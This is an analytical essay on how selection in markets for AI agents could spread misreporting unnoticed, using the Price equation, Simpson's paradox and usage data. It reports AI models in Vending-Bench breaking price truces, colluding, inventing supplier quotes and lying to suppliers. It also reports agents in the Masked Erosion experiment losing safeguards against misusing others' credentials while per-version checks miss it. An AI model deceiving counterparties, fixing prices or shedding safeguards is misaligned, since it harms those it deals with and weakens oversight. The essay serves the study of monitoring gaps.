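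In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) applied selection to populations of real language-model agents. They had 12 agents play a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and the other receives twice that amount. The richer half survived each generation. New agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, so successful strategies could carry over to the next generation.

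The selection rule was the same for every population, but the results differed by model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the most cooperative, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude populations did better. Results also differed between runs of the same model.

The game measured cooperation, which doesn't guarantee honesty. Generosity could also be rewarded in this game, because donors could see how a potential recipient had treated others. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that selection for success pushes every population of agents in the same direction.

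### Choosing a shopkeeper by its profits

A buyer might use results like those from Vending-Bench to choose an agent, though the benchmark itself has no generations. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2* by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Models are ranked by their final bank balance. In a variant called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

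In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the solo ranking with an average of $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $9,619. In the Arena, Opus 5 made price truces with Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and then broke 11 of them, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

The earnings come from the solo game, which has no rivals to betray, so they don't show that the model that cheated most earned most. The technology news site TechFeed reports that Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

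Sol's two broken truces also mattered. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle, got its rivals to agree, and immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched Sol's price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

A buyer who looked only at solo profit in July would have chosen Opus 5. That agent invented competing quotes to push suppliers' prices down, and it paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. The buyer might not mind, because suppliers neither use nor choose the agent, and lying to them can benefit the buyer. Such a buyer has less reason to look for lies than one whose agent misreports its own work.

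Two months later, the same buyer would have chosen differently, because by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for.

However, running Astra for the simulated year cost $810 in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting fees reduces Astra's lead to about $380. The leaderboard lists a margin of error of more than $1,000 either way for Astra's average, so luck could easily determine whether a buyer ended up with the model that lied or the one that didn't.

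Claude models that behaved better have tended to earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that model more honest but less profitable than its predecessors. Opus 5 earned more and behaved worse. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and earned $9,235, though it still lied to suppliers. However, each release changed much besides honesty.

In one of those lies, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda, when it was paying $1.35 and its current supplier had refused to sell for $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie got the model a lower price offer. The model still earned less total profit than its predecessor, so gaining from a lie in one transaction doesn't guarantee higher profit overall.

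Three models are too few to establish a relationship between misconduct and profit, even if the profits and the broken truces came from the same game. If misconduct had nothing to do with profit, the top earner would still be the worst offender one time in three. Running each model again would make its average more precise but wouldn't add to the number of models. The models also differ in how well they find suppliers, set prices and keep track of stock. A better experiment would run one model many times with different instructions about honesty and compare the profits.

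The number of broken truces is also a poor measure of how untrustworthy a model is, because it depends on how many truces the model made. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 truces and Sol broke two, but if Opus 5 made five times as many agreements as Sol, their rates of betrayal would be similar.

### What the simulated markets leave out

Most customers in these experiments choose once and never find out what they bought. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The personas who preferred that pitch never received the case, whereas real buyers would have it within days and could return it or shop elsewhere next time.

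El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. They also expect AI assistants to do more of the shopping, which would make simulated customers a more realistic stand-in. But the assistant's owner would still receive the product and could notice that it didn't match the description.

The bidding experiments don't include reputation, because clients have no record of a bidder's past contracts. If they did, a single bad review could make the online-shop developer's false promise of a 14-day delivery unprofitable. Vending-Bench is closer to a market with reputation, because an agent deals with suppliers and rivals over a simulated year, but a new supplier still believed a price that Opus 5.5 had invented.

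No one in these markets faces a regulator or a court either. El and Zou based their test for deceptive marketing on a US consumer protection law, but the model faced no penalty when a pitch was flagged. In the Arena, management accepted agents' complaints but never acted on them. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might break US antitrust law, but later moved towards it anyway.

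Finally, nobody in these experiments withdraws an agent for doing harm. A bidder caught by the auditor keeps competing, since the auditor has no influence on the contest. In Eicher's simulation, a harmful model disappears only if it scores badly on the test. Eicher suggests that future versions could impose a catastrophic penalty once a belief becomes harmful enough, which would resemble a developer withdrawing a product after a scandal.

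These features would probably make deception less profitable where customers can discover it. They would matter much less for claims customers can't check, such as the support agent's supposed search for a cheaper plan.

Andon Labs has also begun to have agents sell to real customers. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two and lost $503. Customers can complain, ask for refunds or sue, but there are far too few sales to separate an agent's skill from luck.

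## Why can no single agent's logs show the change?

In the simulated markets, the researchers could see every competitor. A company that runs a real agent mostly sees its own logs, which record users' requests, the tools the agent called and the answers it gave. Those logs can show that the agent has started behaving differently. But the average behavior across agents can also change because the mix of agents changes, as it did when the support company kept only prompt B.

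### The Price equation

Around 1970, George Price published an equation that separates these two kinds of change. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it in a few lines that apply directly to agents. Here, *i* stands for any one variant, and Σ means adding up over all variants.

- *q*ᵢ is the variant's share of use at the start of a period, and *q*ᵢ′ is the share that it and its successors have at the end. The shares add up to 1 both times.
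- *z*ᵢ is its trait at the start, here the percentage of failed tasks that it reports as successes, and *z*ᵢ′ is the trait at the end.
- Δ*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ is the change within that lineage.
- *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ′ / *q*ᵢ is its relative fitness. A value above 1 means that it gained share.
- *z̄* is the usage-weighted mean of the trait at the start, *z̄*′ is the mean at the end, and Δ*z̄* is the difference.

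The two means are

*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ and *z̄*′ = Σ *q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′

By definition *q*ᵢ′ equals *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, and *z*ᵢ′ equals *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ. Putting both into the second mean and subtracting the first gives

Δ*z̄* = (Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − *z̄*) + Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ

The bracket is a covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Average relative fitness is always 1, because the final shares add up to 1, so the product of the averages here is simply *z̄*. That leaves the Price equation:

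Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ

The covariance measures selection and is positive when variants with more of the trait gain share. The remaining sum is the average change within lineages, which includes the effects of retraining, edited prompts and anything else that alters what a lineage does.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. It also can't distinguish deception that spreads because it wins customers from deception that spreads by hitchhiking on another trait or by luck, since the covariance would be the same.

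### Three agents over a year

Suppose three companies sell rival agents called A, B and C. Each agent misreports a fixed percentage of its failed tasks, and its use multiplies by a fixed factor every month.

| Variant | Failed tasks misreported | Monthly growth factor | Share at start | Share after 1 month | Share after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.0 | 50% | 45.9% | 8.2% |
| B | 4% | 1.1 | 30% | 30.3% | 15.4% |
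| C | 8% | 1.3 | 20% | 23.9% | 76.4% |

The usage-weighted mean at the start is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.8 percent. (Weighting by use assumes that all three fail equally often. If they don't, the weights should be their shares of failed tasks.) The average growth factor is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.09, and dividing each variant's factor by 1.09 gives its relative fitness. It is slightly quicker to take the covariance with the raw factors and divide at the end:

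- average of growth factor × misreporting: 0.5 × 1.0 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1.3 × 8 = 4.4
- product of the two averages: 1.09 × 3.8 = 4.142
- covariance: 4.4 − 4.142 = 0.258
- change in the mean: 0.258 / 1.09 = 0.24 percentage points

The mean after one month is therefore about 4.04 percent. Nothing changed within any lineage, so selection accounts for the whole rise. Repeating the calculation with each month's new shares gives a mean of about 6.9 percent after twelve months, and every monthly rise is under 0.3 percentage points.

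Meanwhile, A's monitor shows a false report rate of 2 percent every month, B's shows 4 percent and C's shows 8 percent. By the end of the year, C's company sees about 23 times as many false reports, but it also handles 23 times as many tasks, so the increase looks like ordinary growth.

The sales figures also look good. If the trait in the equation is fitness itself, as in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. So if the variants don't change, average growth can only rise or stay level. In this example, monthly growth in total use rises from 9 percent in the first month to 24 percent at the end of the year.

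### Every agent improves and the average gets worse

Real companies change their products. Suppose all three cut their misreporting by a tenth over the year, to 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 percent. Every monitor shows an improvement, yet the mean rises from 3.8 to 6.2 percent because selection adds 3.1 points and the improvements subtract only 0.7. To hold the mean at 3.8 percent, all three companies would have had to cut misreporting by about 45 percent.

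A pattern that holds in every subgroup can reverse when the data are pooled, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives the example of a medical treatment that goes with a higher recovery rate among patients as a whole but a lower one among men and among women. In the original example, the three rates stay fixed, so misreporting has no trend in A, B or C, but it rises steeply in the market as a whole. This fits a special case that *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the pooled data but not in any subgroup.

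*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, applies the idea to safety. It describes a "Simpson's paradox of safety", in which each agent meets its safety requirements while competition moves the population towards unsafe behaviour. Lin and colleagues conclude that evaluating agents in isolation cannot detect this. Their argument is conceptual, and the survey's case studies test attacks on two agent frameworks rather than following a market. They are also concerned with collective behaviour that emerges when agents interact, whereas A, B and C never need to interact.

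A safety threshold for each agent offers limited protection. If a regulator required every agent to misreport fewer than 10 percent of failed tasks, all three agents in the example would pass every month. The rule limits the mean, which can never exceed the rate of the worst variant, but it still allows the mean to rise from 3.8 to almost 8 percent. If each agent's rate stays fixed, the number of false reports rises elevenfold in a year, because total use grows sixfold and the mean rate nearly doubles.

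Changes in the mix have shifted averages in real data about AI, although not yet in data about agents' honesty. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) breaks down changes in how exposed hiring is to generative AI. The early increase came mostly from employers hiring for a different mix of jobs, and changes within job categories mattered more only later. An analyst who watched a single category would probably have missed much of the early increase.

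*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) similarly splits changes in scientists' use of models with downloadable weights, grouping papers by whether their authors have links to China. Its formula weights changes within groups by the average of their starting and final shares, while the Price equation weights them by the final shares. For the three improving agents, the paper's formula would attribute 2.9 points to the mix and −0.5 to the agents, instead of 3.1 and −0.7. The total is the same, but an analyst should choose the formula before seeing the results.

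### Alarms that compare an agent with its own past

Engineers usually monitor agents for faults, meaning departures from normal behavior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking each agent's failure rate over time and treats a sudden spike as a sign of a regression or changed inputs. This check would miss the change here because the failure rate never spikes in any of the three variants.

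The guide also recommends tracking how often tasks need a person to step in and treating a rising rate as an early warning. This rate can cover many agents, so it would shift if the mix of agents changed. But if work moves to agents configured to ask for approval less often, the rate falls, and a company is more likely to welcome that than to investigate it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a much more careful monitor for banks. For an agent in the highest risk tier, the bank collects at least 500 samples of the agent's written reasoning, and staff check at least a tenth of them. Software turns each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the lists into a baseline. It then measures how far the average of the agent's latest 100 samples has moved from that baseline. In a simulation with 17 agents and synthetic data, the monitor flagged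 all seven agents whose reasoning the researchers had shifted and none of the other ten.

So the monitor can work correctly and still miss selection. The bank's reviewers might object to C's false reports before they certify the baseline. If they don't, C's existing behavior becomes the standard for judging C, and the monitor detects no deviation as C takes over the market.

### New versions start a new record

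In the same design, when the underlying model is updated, the system suspends the agent, invalidates its baseline, clears its recent samples and requires it to pass its tests again. This makes sense because a baseline built on the old model may not apply to the new one. But it also means the drift monitor starts from zero at every release. If C's successor misreports 9 percent of failed tasks and the next one misreports 10 percent, each could pass its tests and have its own rate recorded as normal.

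New names cause the same trouble for outsiders. When C's company launches a successor under another name, a chart with one line per product shows C ending and an unknown product beginning. Without a record of descent, a reader can't tell that the two belong to one lineage. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can also shift while its public name stays the same.

Lin and colleagues warn that an auditor who compares each version of an agent with its parent may see nothing wrong at any step, even though a comparison across ten generations could reveal that no recognisable safety mechanism is left.

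In *Masked Erosion* (2026), So, Liu and Long produced something close to this in the laboratory. Their agent kept notes with login details for several apps, and some tasks contained a trap, a working credential that belonged to another user. Four written safeguards told the agent not to use it. With the main model, two of the safeguards were each enough alone. In each generation, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard, and an automatic gate compared the edited agent with its parent on 40 tasks, about four of which contained the trap.

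When the gate kept any version that solved more tasks, five of six runs ended with the agent unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. The early deletions looked harmless because another safeguard still prevented misuse. Three of the gates together accepted 32 such deletions, and the 114 trap tasks in those comparisons showed no new misuse.

A stricter statistical test kept the agent protected in all six of its runs. It did worse in a second environment, where the safeguards slowed the agent, so deleting them brought real gains. There, the agent lost its protection in 7 of 12 runs with the same model.

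In one run with a gate that checked every trap task in the batch, the final agent had lost three safeguards but misused credentials only 2.5 percent of the time. When the researchers gave a weaker model the same instructions, it misused credentials 57.5 percent of the time. The original model's logs would have shown almost no sign of this, because a missing backup has no visible effect until something else fails.

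These experiments concern change within a lineage rather than shifts between rival agents, and the researchers made most of the deletions deliberately. They show that comparing each agent with its parent can miss the loss of safeguards, but they don't measure how often companies lose safeguards this way.

### Who holds which records

C's company could work out its own 8 percent but not the covariance, which also requires the misreporting rates and growth of A and B.

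The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the businesses that deploy it share that information, which they may be unable to do because activity logs can contain personal data. Even within one organisation, logs are often scattered across systems, and some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

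The report limits "monitoring" to measurements of an AI system itself and leaves out how widely people adopt it. This limit reasonably keeps a large subject manageable, but it means that one group of specialists studies behaviour while another counts users. The Price equation requires both sets of numbers for the same variants.

Rao and colleagues also describe harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one case. A customer who is told that a fault is fixed when it isn't has a minor grievance. An increase from 3.8 to 6.9 percent means 31 more such customers for every 1,000 failed tasks, and none of them can tell that the rate has risen.

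### The variants that disappeared

A year after the support company dropped prompts A and C, it may have logs only for prompt B. Storage costs money and customer conversations are sensitive, so it has reasons to delete the rest. Banks are better placed, since they usually keep records for seven years, according to Narayanan and Nagaraj. Without the old logs, the company can see that its agents misreport 9 percent of failed tasks, but not that the average used to be 6 percent.

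Studying only what lasted leads to *survivorship bias*. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) imagines a study finding that successful software start-ups tend to have technically skilled founders and plenty of venture capital. Many failed start-ups had both too, but they aren't in the data. Similarly, if every agent still on sale sounds overconfident, we can't tell whether overconfidence helped without checking the agents that were withdrawn.

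The bias can also make deception look safer than it is. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) recounts how wartime analysts recommended armour where returning aircraft had bullet holes, although aircraft hit in the fatal places never came back. Suppose customers abandon any agent they catch lying. The surviving agents' logs would then show many false reports but few angry customers, and a reader might conclude that customers don't mind being lied to.

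Variants can drop out of a record unannounced. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that in March and April 2025, 205 of the site's 243 public models were averaging ten or fewer contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The site showed the top ten models more often, so it recorded the fewest contests for models that were already losing. The effect was also uneven across types of model, and about 87 percent of open-weight models dropped out this way.

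### What individual logs are still needed for

An agent's own logs are still needed to measure the misreporting rates. A table of successes and failures isn't enough, particularly if a task counts as a success whenever the agent claims one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that benchmark scores show what an agent achieved, but only the logs show how and why. To find misreports, someone has to compare the agent's claim that it fixed a fault with the actions it took.

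That work would produce the figure of 8 percent for C. C's logs would not show that C began with a fifth of the market, that A did not grow while C grew by 30 percent a month, or that a fourth agent with a rate of 1 percent had closed the year before.

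## What do adoption, usage and revenue data record about agent variants?

To apply the Price equation to agents on the market, an analyst needs records that identify each variant, give its share of use at two or more dates, link it to the variants it descends from, and measure a trait, such as its rate of false reports. Several records of real deployment meet one or two of these requirements, and each has different gaps.

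### Requests sent through OpenRouter

The most detailed record of which models people use comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to several hundred language models through a single connection. A developer picks a model, and OpenRouter passes the request to a firm that runs that model. OpenRouter logs the model, the time and the number of tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write and that developers pay for.

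*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had only details such as timing and length, plus topic labels that OpenRouter's software attached to about 0.25 percent of prompts. They did not see the prompts or answers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used a licensed version of the data that runs to April 2026. This version has an entry for each anonymous account, model and day, and distinguishes even neighbouring versions of a model, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

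These logs identify models well but variants poorly. If the support company sent its traffic through OpenRouter, prompts A, B and C would appear as one account using one model, so the logs would show hardly any sign of the company dropping A and C.

Data on applications, the products that developers build on these models, come a little closer to tracking agent variants. Borri and colleagues found that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in April 2026. An application that stays with one model is almost a variant, but its developers can rewrite the prompt without the change appearing in the log.

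Model names can also make usage data hard to interpret. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected OpenRouter's public figures for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and had to clean up many model names by hand. Developers sometimes test a model under a false name before its release, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha". The researchers count the two as separate models, so in a fitness calculation Optimus Alpha would appear to die out just as an unrelated model took off.

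OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and its customers are disproportionately software developers and young companies. By late 2025, programming made up about half of its use. This makes it a poor sample for studying deception, which should be least advantageous in work that buyers can easily check, such as programming.

### The growth of agent use

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, count tokens as "agentic" if the model ends its response by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or edit a file. By this measure, agents went from almost nothing to most of OpenRouter's traffic in 20 months:

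| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 120.2 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

The share was flat in the summer of 2025. It rose every month after 29 September, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. The timing suggests that more capable agents attracted the traffic, although other companies also released new models during those months.

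Agents gained this share while other uses also grew. Between September 2025 and September 2026, agentic tokens grew about 200-fold and all other tokens grew nearly sixfold. A use of AI can therefore lose share quickly even as it grows.

Token counts also exaggerate how many tasks agents perform, because an agent makes many requests during one task and often resends much of the same text. OpenRouter classified a sample of requests from June to October 2026 by type of task. Agent tasks and coding together made up about two-thirds of the tokens, but their requests averaged about 48,000 and 61,000 tokens respectively, compared with 9,500 for everything else. Dividing each group's tokens by its average request size suggests that agent tasks and coding made up only about a quarter of requests.

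How to weight the variants depends on the question. To estimate how many customers receive a false report, an analyst should weight each variant by its number of failed tasks. OpenRouter's logs don't record whether a task failed, or even where one task ends and the next begins.

### Shares of tokens and shares of spending

In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models processed 48.4 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but brought in 15.3 percent of the revenue, according to Borri and colleagues. Tokens from closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, therefore cost about five times as much on average as tokens from open-weight models.

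This gap could change an estimate of how honestly models report failure. Suppose, using invented rates, that open-weight models misreported 6 percent of failed tasks and closed models 3 percent. The average would be about 4.5 percent weighted by tokens and 3.5 percent weighted by spending. Tokens are closer to what users encounter, while spending is closer to what keeps a developer in business and pays for its next model.

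Even the direction of change can depend on whether market share is measured in tokens or spending. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all market shares. With shares in percentages, it is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the index for model developers fell from 1,509 to 1,117 by tokens but rose from 1,996 to 3,436 by spending. This is equivalent to going from about seven equal firms to nine by tokens, and from five to about three by spending. A trait common among the top-earning developers could therefore appear to become more common in revenue data and less common in token data.

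Published estimates of the open-weight share of tokens also differ for the same website. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open-weight models stayed below 30 percent, but their later analysis has the share peaking at 45 percent in August 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites another study that put closed models at roughly 80 percent between May and September that year, which would leave about 20 percent for open-weight models. Researchers treat free requests, renamed models and missing days differently, so an analyst who combined their figures could mistake differences in method for a change in the market.

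The trend since then seems large enough to hold despite such problems. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories accounted for only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. Their absolute use was still growing, but their relative fitness, in the report's terms, was below 1.

### New models often replace their own predecessors

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of the market that month. They had about 30 percent in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year.

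Demirer and colleagues find that new models gain users in different ways, so what looks like rapid selection may not always be selection. Each new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly drew users from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without any immediate fall in the use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where economists discussed this work, likewise reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another developer's models.

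Businesses seem to behave similarly. According to figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 66 percent of enterprise teams had upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier in the past year, while only 11 percent had changed supplier.

How much selection the Price equation shows depends on how an analyst classifies these upgrades. Suppose a new Sonnet misreports 6 percent of failed tasks, its predecessor misreported 4 percent, and every user upgrades. If the analyst treats the two models as one lineage, its share hasn't changed, so the rise of two percentage points is a change within the lineage. If the analyst treats them as separate variants, the new one has gained share from the old one, and the same rise counts as selection.

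Treating an old model and its successor as one lineage seems more accurate if the developer retires the old model, since users then have no choice. If both remain on sale, users are choosing between them. OpenRouter's logs show when users switch models, but not why they switch or which model a new one descends from. An analyst has to infer descent from names, which don't show whether one company distilled its model from another's.

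How fast rankings change also depends on the measure. In early 2026, Borri and colleagues found that an average of 35 percent of the top ten models by tokens, and 80 percent of the top ten by requests, were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. The top ten developers changed less, with 85 percent by tokens and 90 percent by requests remaining. Lineages in this market seem to outlast individual models, which supports Dalla Riva's proposal to treat lineages as the unit of selection.

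### What makes people switch

Aubakirova and colleagues compared models and found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This correlation probably understates how much a price cut would attract users, because better models tend to cost more.

Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing firms that run the same open-weight model. A firm that charged 1 percent less processed about 1.1 percent more tokens. Borri and colleagues used the same controls with more detailed data and found no statistically significant effect of price. The disagreement hardly matters for the question of deception, because users who move between firms running the same model get nearly the same behaviour from each.

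Capability explains more of the usage, but not all of it. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores on a combined index of eight benchmarks, yet they processed a minority of tokens throughout 2025. Users apparently valued something that the index doesn't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest brand reputation, privacy concerns, better customer support and differences in capability that benchmarks miss. A more confident or flattering manner could also contribute, but these data can't separate it from these other factors.

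Temporary offers can also affect market share. xAI gave Grok Code Fast 1 away for a time, so Aubakirova and colleagues leave the company out of one of their comparisons. If a free model also happened to misreport more failures, misreporting would spread by hitchhiking, because users would be choosing the model for its price.

### Users who stay

Retention may be the closest measure in these data to the renewals the support company cared about. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first used a model and tracked how many came back. About 40 percent of users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were active in the fifth month, and the share was similar for those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro that June. Later groups left much faster. For other models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, no group stayed.

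The researchers call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. In their account, a new model occasionally solves a problem that no earlier one could, and the users who had that problem build their systems around it. People who arrive later are mostly experimenting. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and returned, which the researchers take to mean that they had tested the alternatives and found them worse.

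These explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the shape of the curves, without seeing any of the work. People who adopt a model in its first weeks may simply be more committed users. Borri and colleagues provide some support for this. Among people trying a new model, 6.9 percent of experienced OpenRouter users were still using it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4 percent of others.

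Their results also show that few accounts that tried one of five leading developers for the first time were still using its models in the twelfth week. Anthropic kept the most, at 12.8 percent, and Meta the fewest, at 6.4 percent.

High retention is as consistent with undiscovered deception as with good service. Customers will probably leave once they discover a false report, so a variant that tells many detectable lies might gain users quickly and lose them a few weeks later. Testing this would require false-report rates for the models in the two retention studies, and neither study includes them.

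### The tools that agents use

Agent variants differ partly in their tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to any compatible agent. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of these tools from public sources, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Stein sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by sending an email or moving money.

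Action tools' share of use, measured by downloads, rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months. Stein attributes this mainly to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein could obtain download counts for 3,854 servers, which offer about a quarter of the tools. These counts don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. A developer might install a server once and use it daily, or install it on 50 test machines and never use it.

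The rise may reflect selection among servers, if developers turned to those that offer more action tools, or redesign, if existing servers added action tools. Stein's data could distinguish the two, since they include both the servers' contents and their downloads over time.

In either case, the trait concerns what a tool allows an agent to do. An agent that can transfer money is more dangerous if it misleads people, but its ability to make transfers is not evidence of whether it misleads them. Stein points out that how much an agent does without asking depends mainly on how people configure it, not on its tools.

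Agents are also beginning to supply the variation themselves. The share of new servers whose code shows signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. In Eicher's simulation, selection soon had no variation left to act on unless new variants kept appearing. Developers of real agents seem unlikely to run out of new variants.

### Copied and edited instructions

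Instruction files record another part of an agent's configuration. Software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub increasingly include a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with instructions for coding agents working on the project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active projects in October 2026 and found such a file in about 26 percent of them, and in 60 percent of the 89 most popular.

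The text of these files shows some signs of common descent:

| Sign of copying or shared origin | Share of projects with instructions |
|---|---|
| Wording or headings typical of an automatic generator | 15.8% |
| A block of text inserted by another software tool | 1.6% |
| A paragraph identical to one in files from at least two other owners | 3.4% |
| Nearly the whole text matches another owner's file | 1.0% |

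About half of the projects with a shared paragraph also contain text from a generator or another tool. That leaves 104 projects, or 1.7 percent, with shared text of some other origin. In 32 projects, the shared text comes from the same set of guidelines for how coding agents should behave.

Inheritance does occur, but most of the visible copying starts from a company's template rather than a rival project. This matters because a template spreads with the product that generates it, whether or not its advice works. The figures probably understate common descent, because developers had edited 82 percent of the instructions after creating them, and the search for identical paragraphs would miss anything they had reworded.

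Copying alone doesn't establish selection, and Zarzycki's census describes the projects only as they stood in October 2026. It also covers only projects that were already popular and still active, so it can't show which instructions the failed projects used. A project's popularity is also a poor measure of its agents' success, since the project may have been popular for years before an agent worked on it.

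Some rules directly concern honesty and oversight. About half of the projects with instructions tell the agent to check its work before declaring it finished. Of the files with rules about writing tests, 8.1 percent forbid trivial tests and 4.9 percent forbid weakening a test to make the code pass.

Projects differ on whether to disclose that an AI did the work. Of the files with rules for the short messages developers attach when they save a change, 7.4 percent forbid crediting the AI and 3.5 percent require it. But of the files with rules for submitting changes for others to review, 5.7 percent require disclosure and 1.9 percent forbid it. An increase in any of these rules over several years would be a measurable change in how agents present themselves to people.

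The classification is rough, however. Language models sorted the statements, and their labels for a statement's subject matched a human reviewer's only 43 to 50 percent of the time. An agent also may not follow a written rule.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, come closer to measuring whether agents follow their rules. They studied 83 software projects that used coding agents and assessed 160 changes to the agents' rules. On average, 49 percent of the relevant code and other files complied with a rule before the change and 72 percent did afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from people tidying the code at the same time.

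This is mostly redesign within a lineage. In a survey of 99 developers, 78 percent said they changed rules to correct the AI's mistakes, usually by adding a new prohibition. In the project histories, however, the most common of the 1,540 changes expanded (29 percent) or enriched (27 percent) the context that the rules gave the agent. Either way, people who notice a fault appear to edit the instructions, as the domestication reply predicts.

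### What revenue figures cover

Public revenue figures usually describe whole companies. According to figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent and Google's rose from 7 to 21 percent. Each company sold many models over those years, and customers ran them with many different prompts and tools, so these shares don't show which agent variants gained or lost.

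The licensed OpenRouter data are much more detailed, with spending for each account, model and day. But they record what developers pay for models, not what those developers' customers pay for the finished agent. If prompt B's false reassurances won the support company more renewals, OpenRouter would record only the cost of running the model, not the company's extra income.

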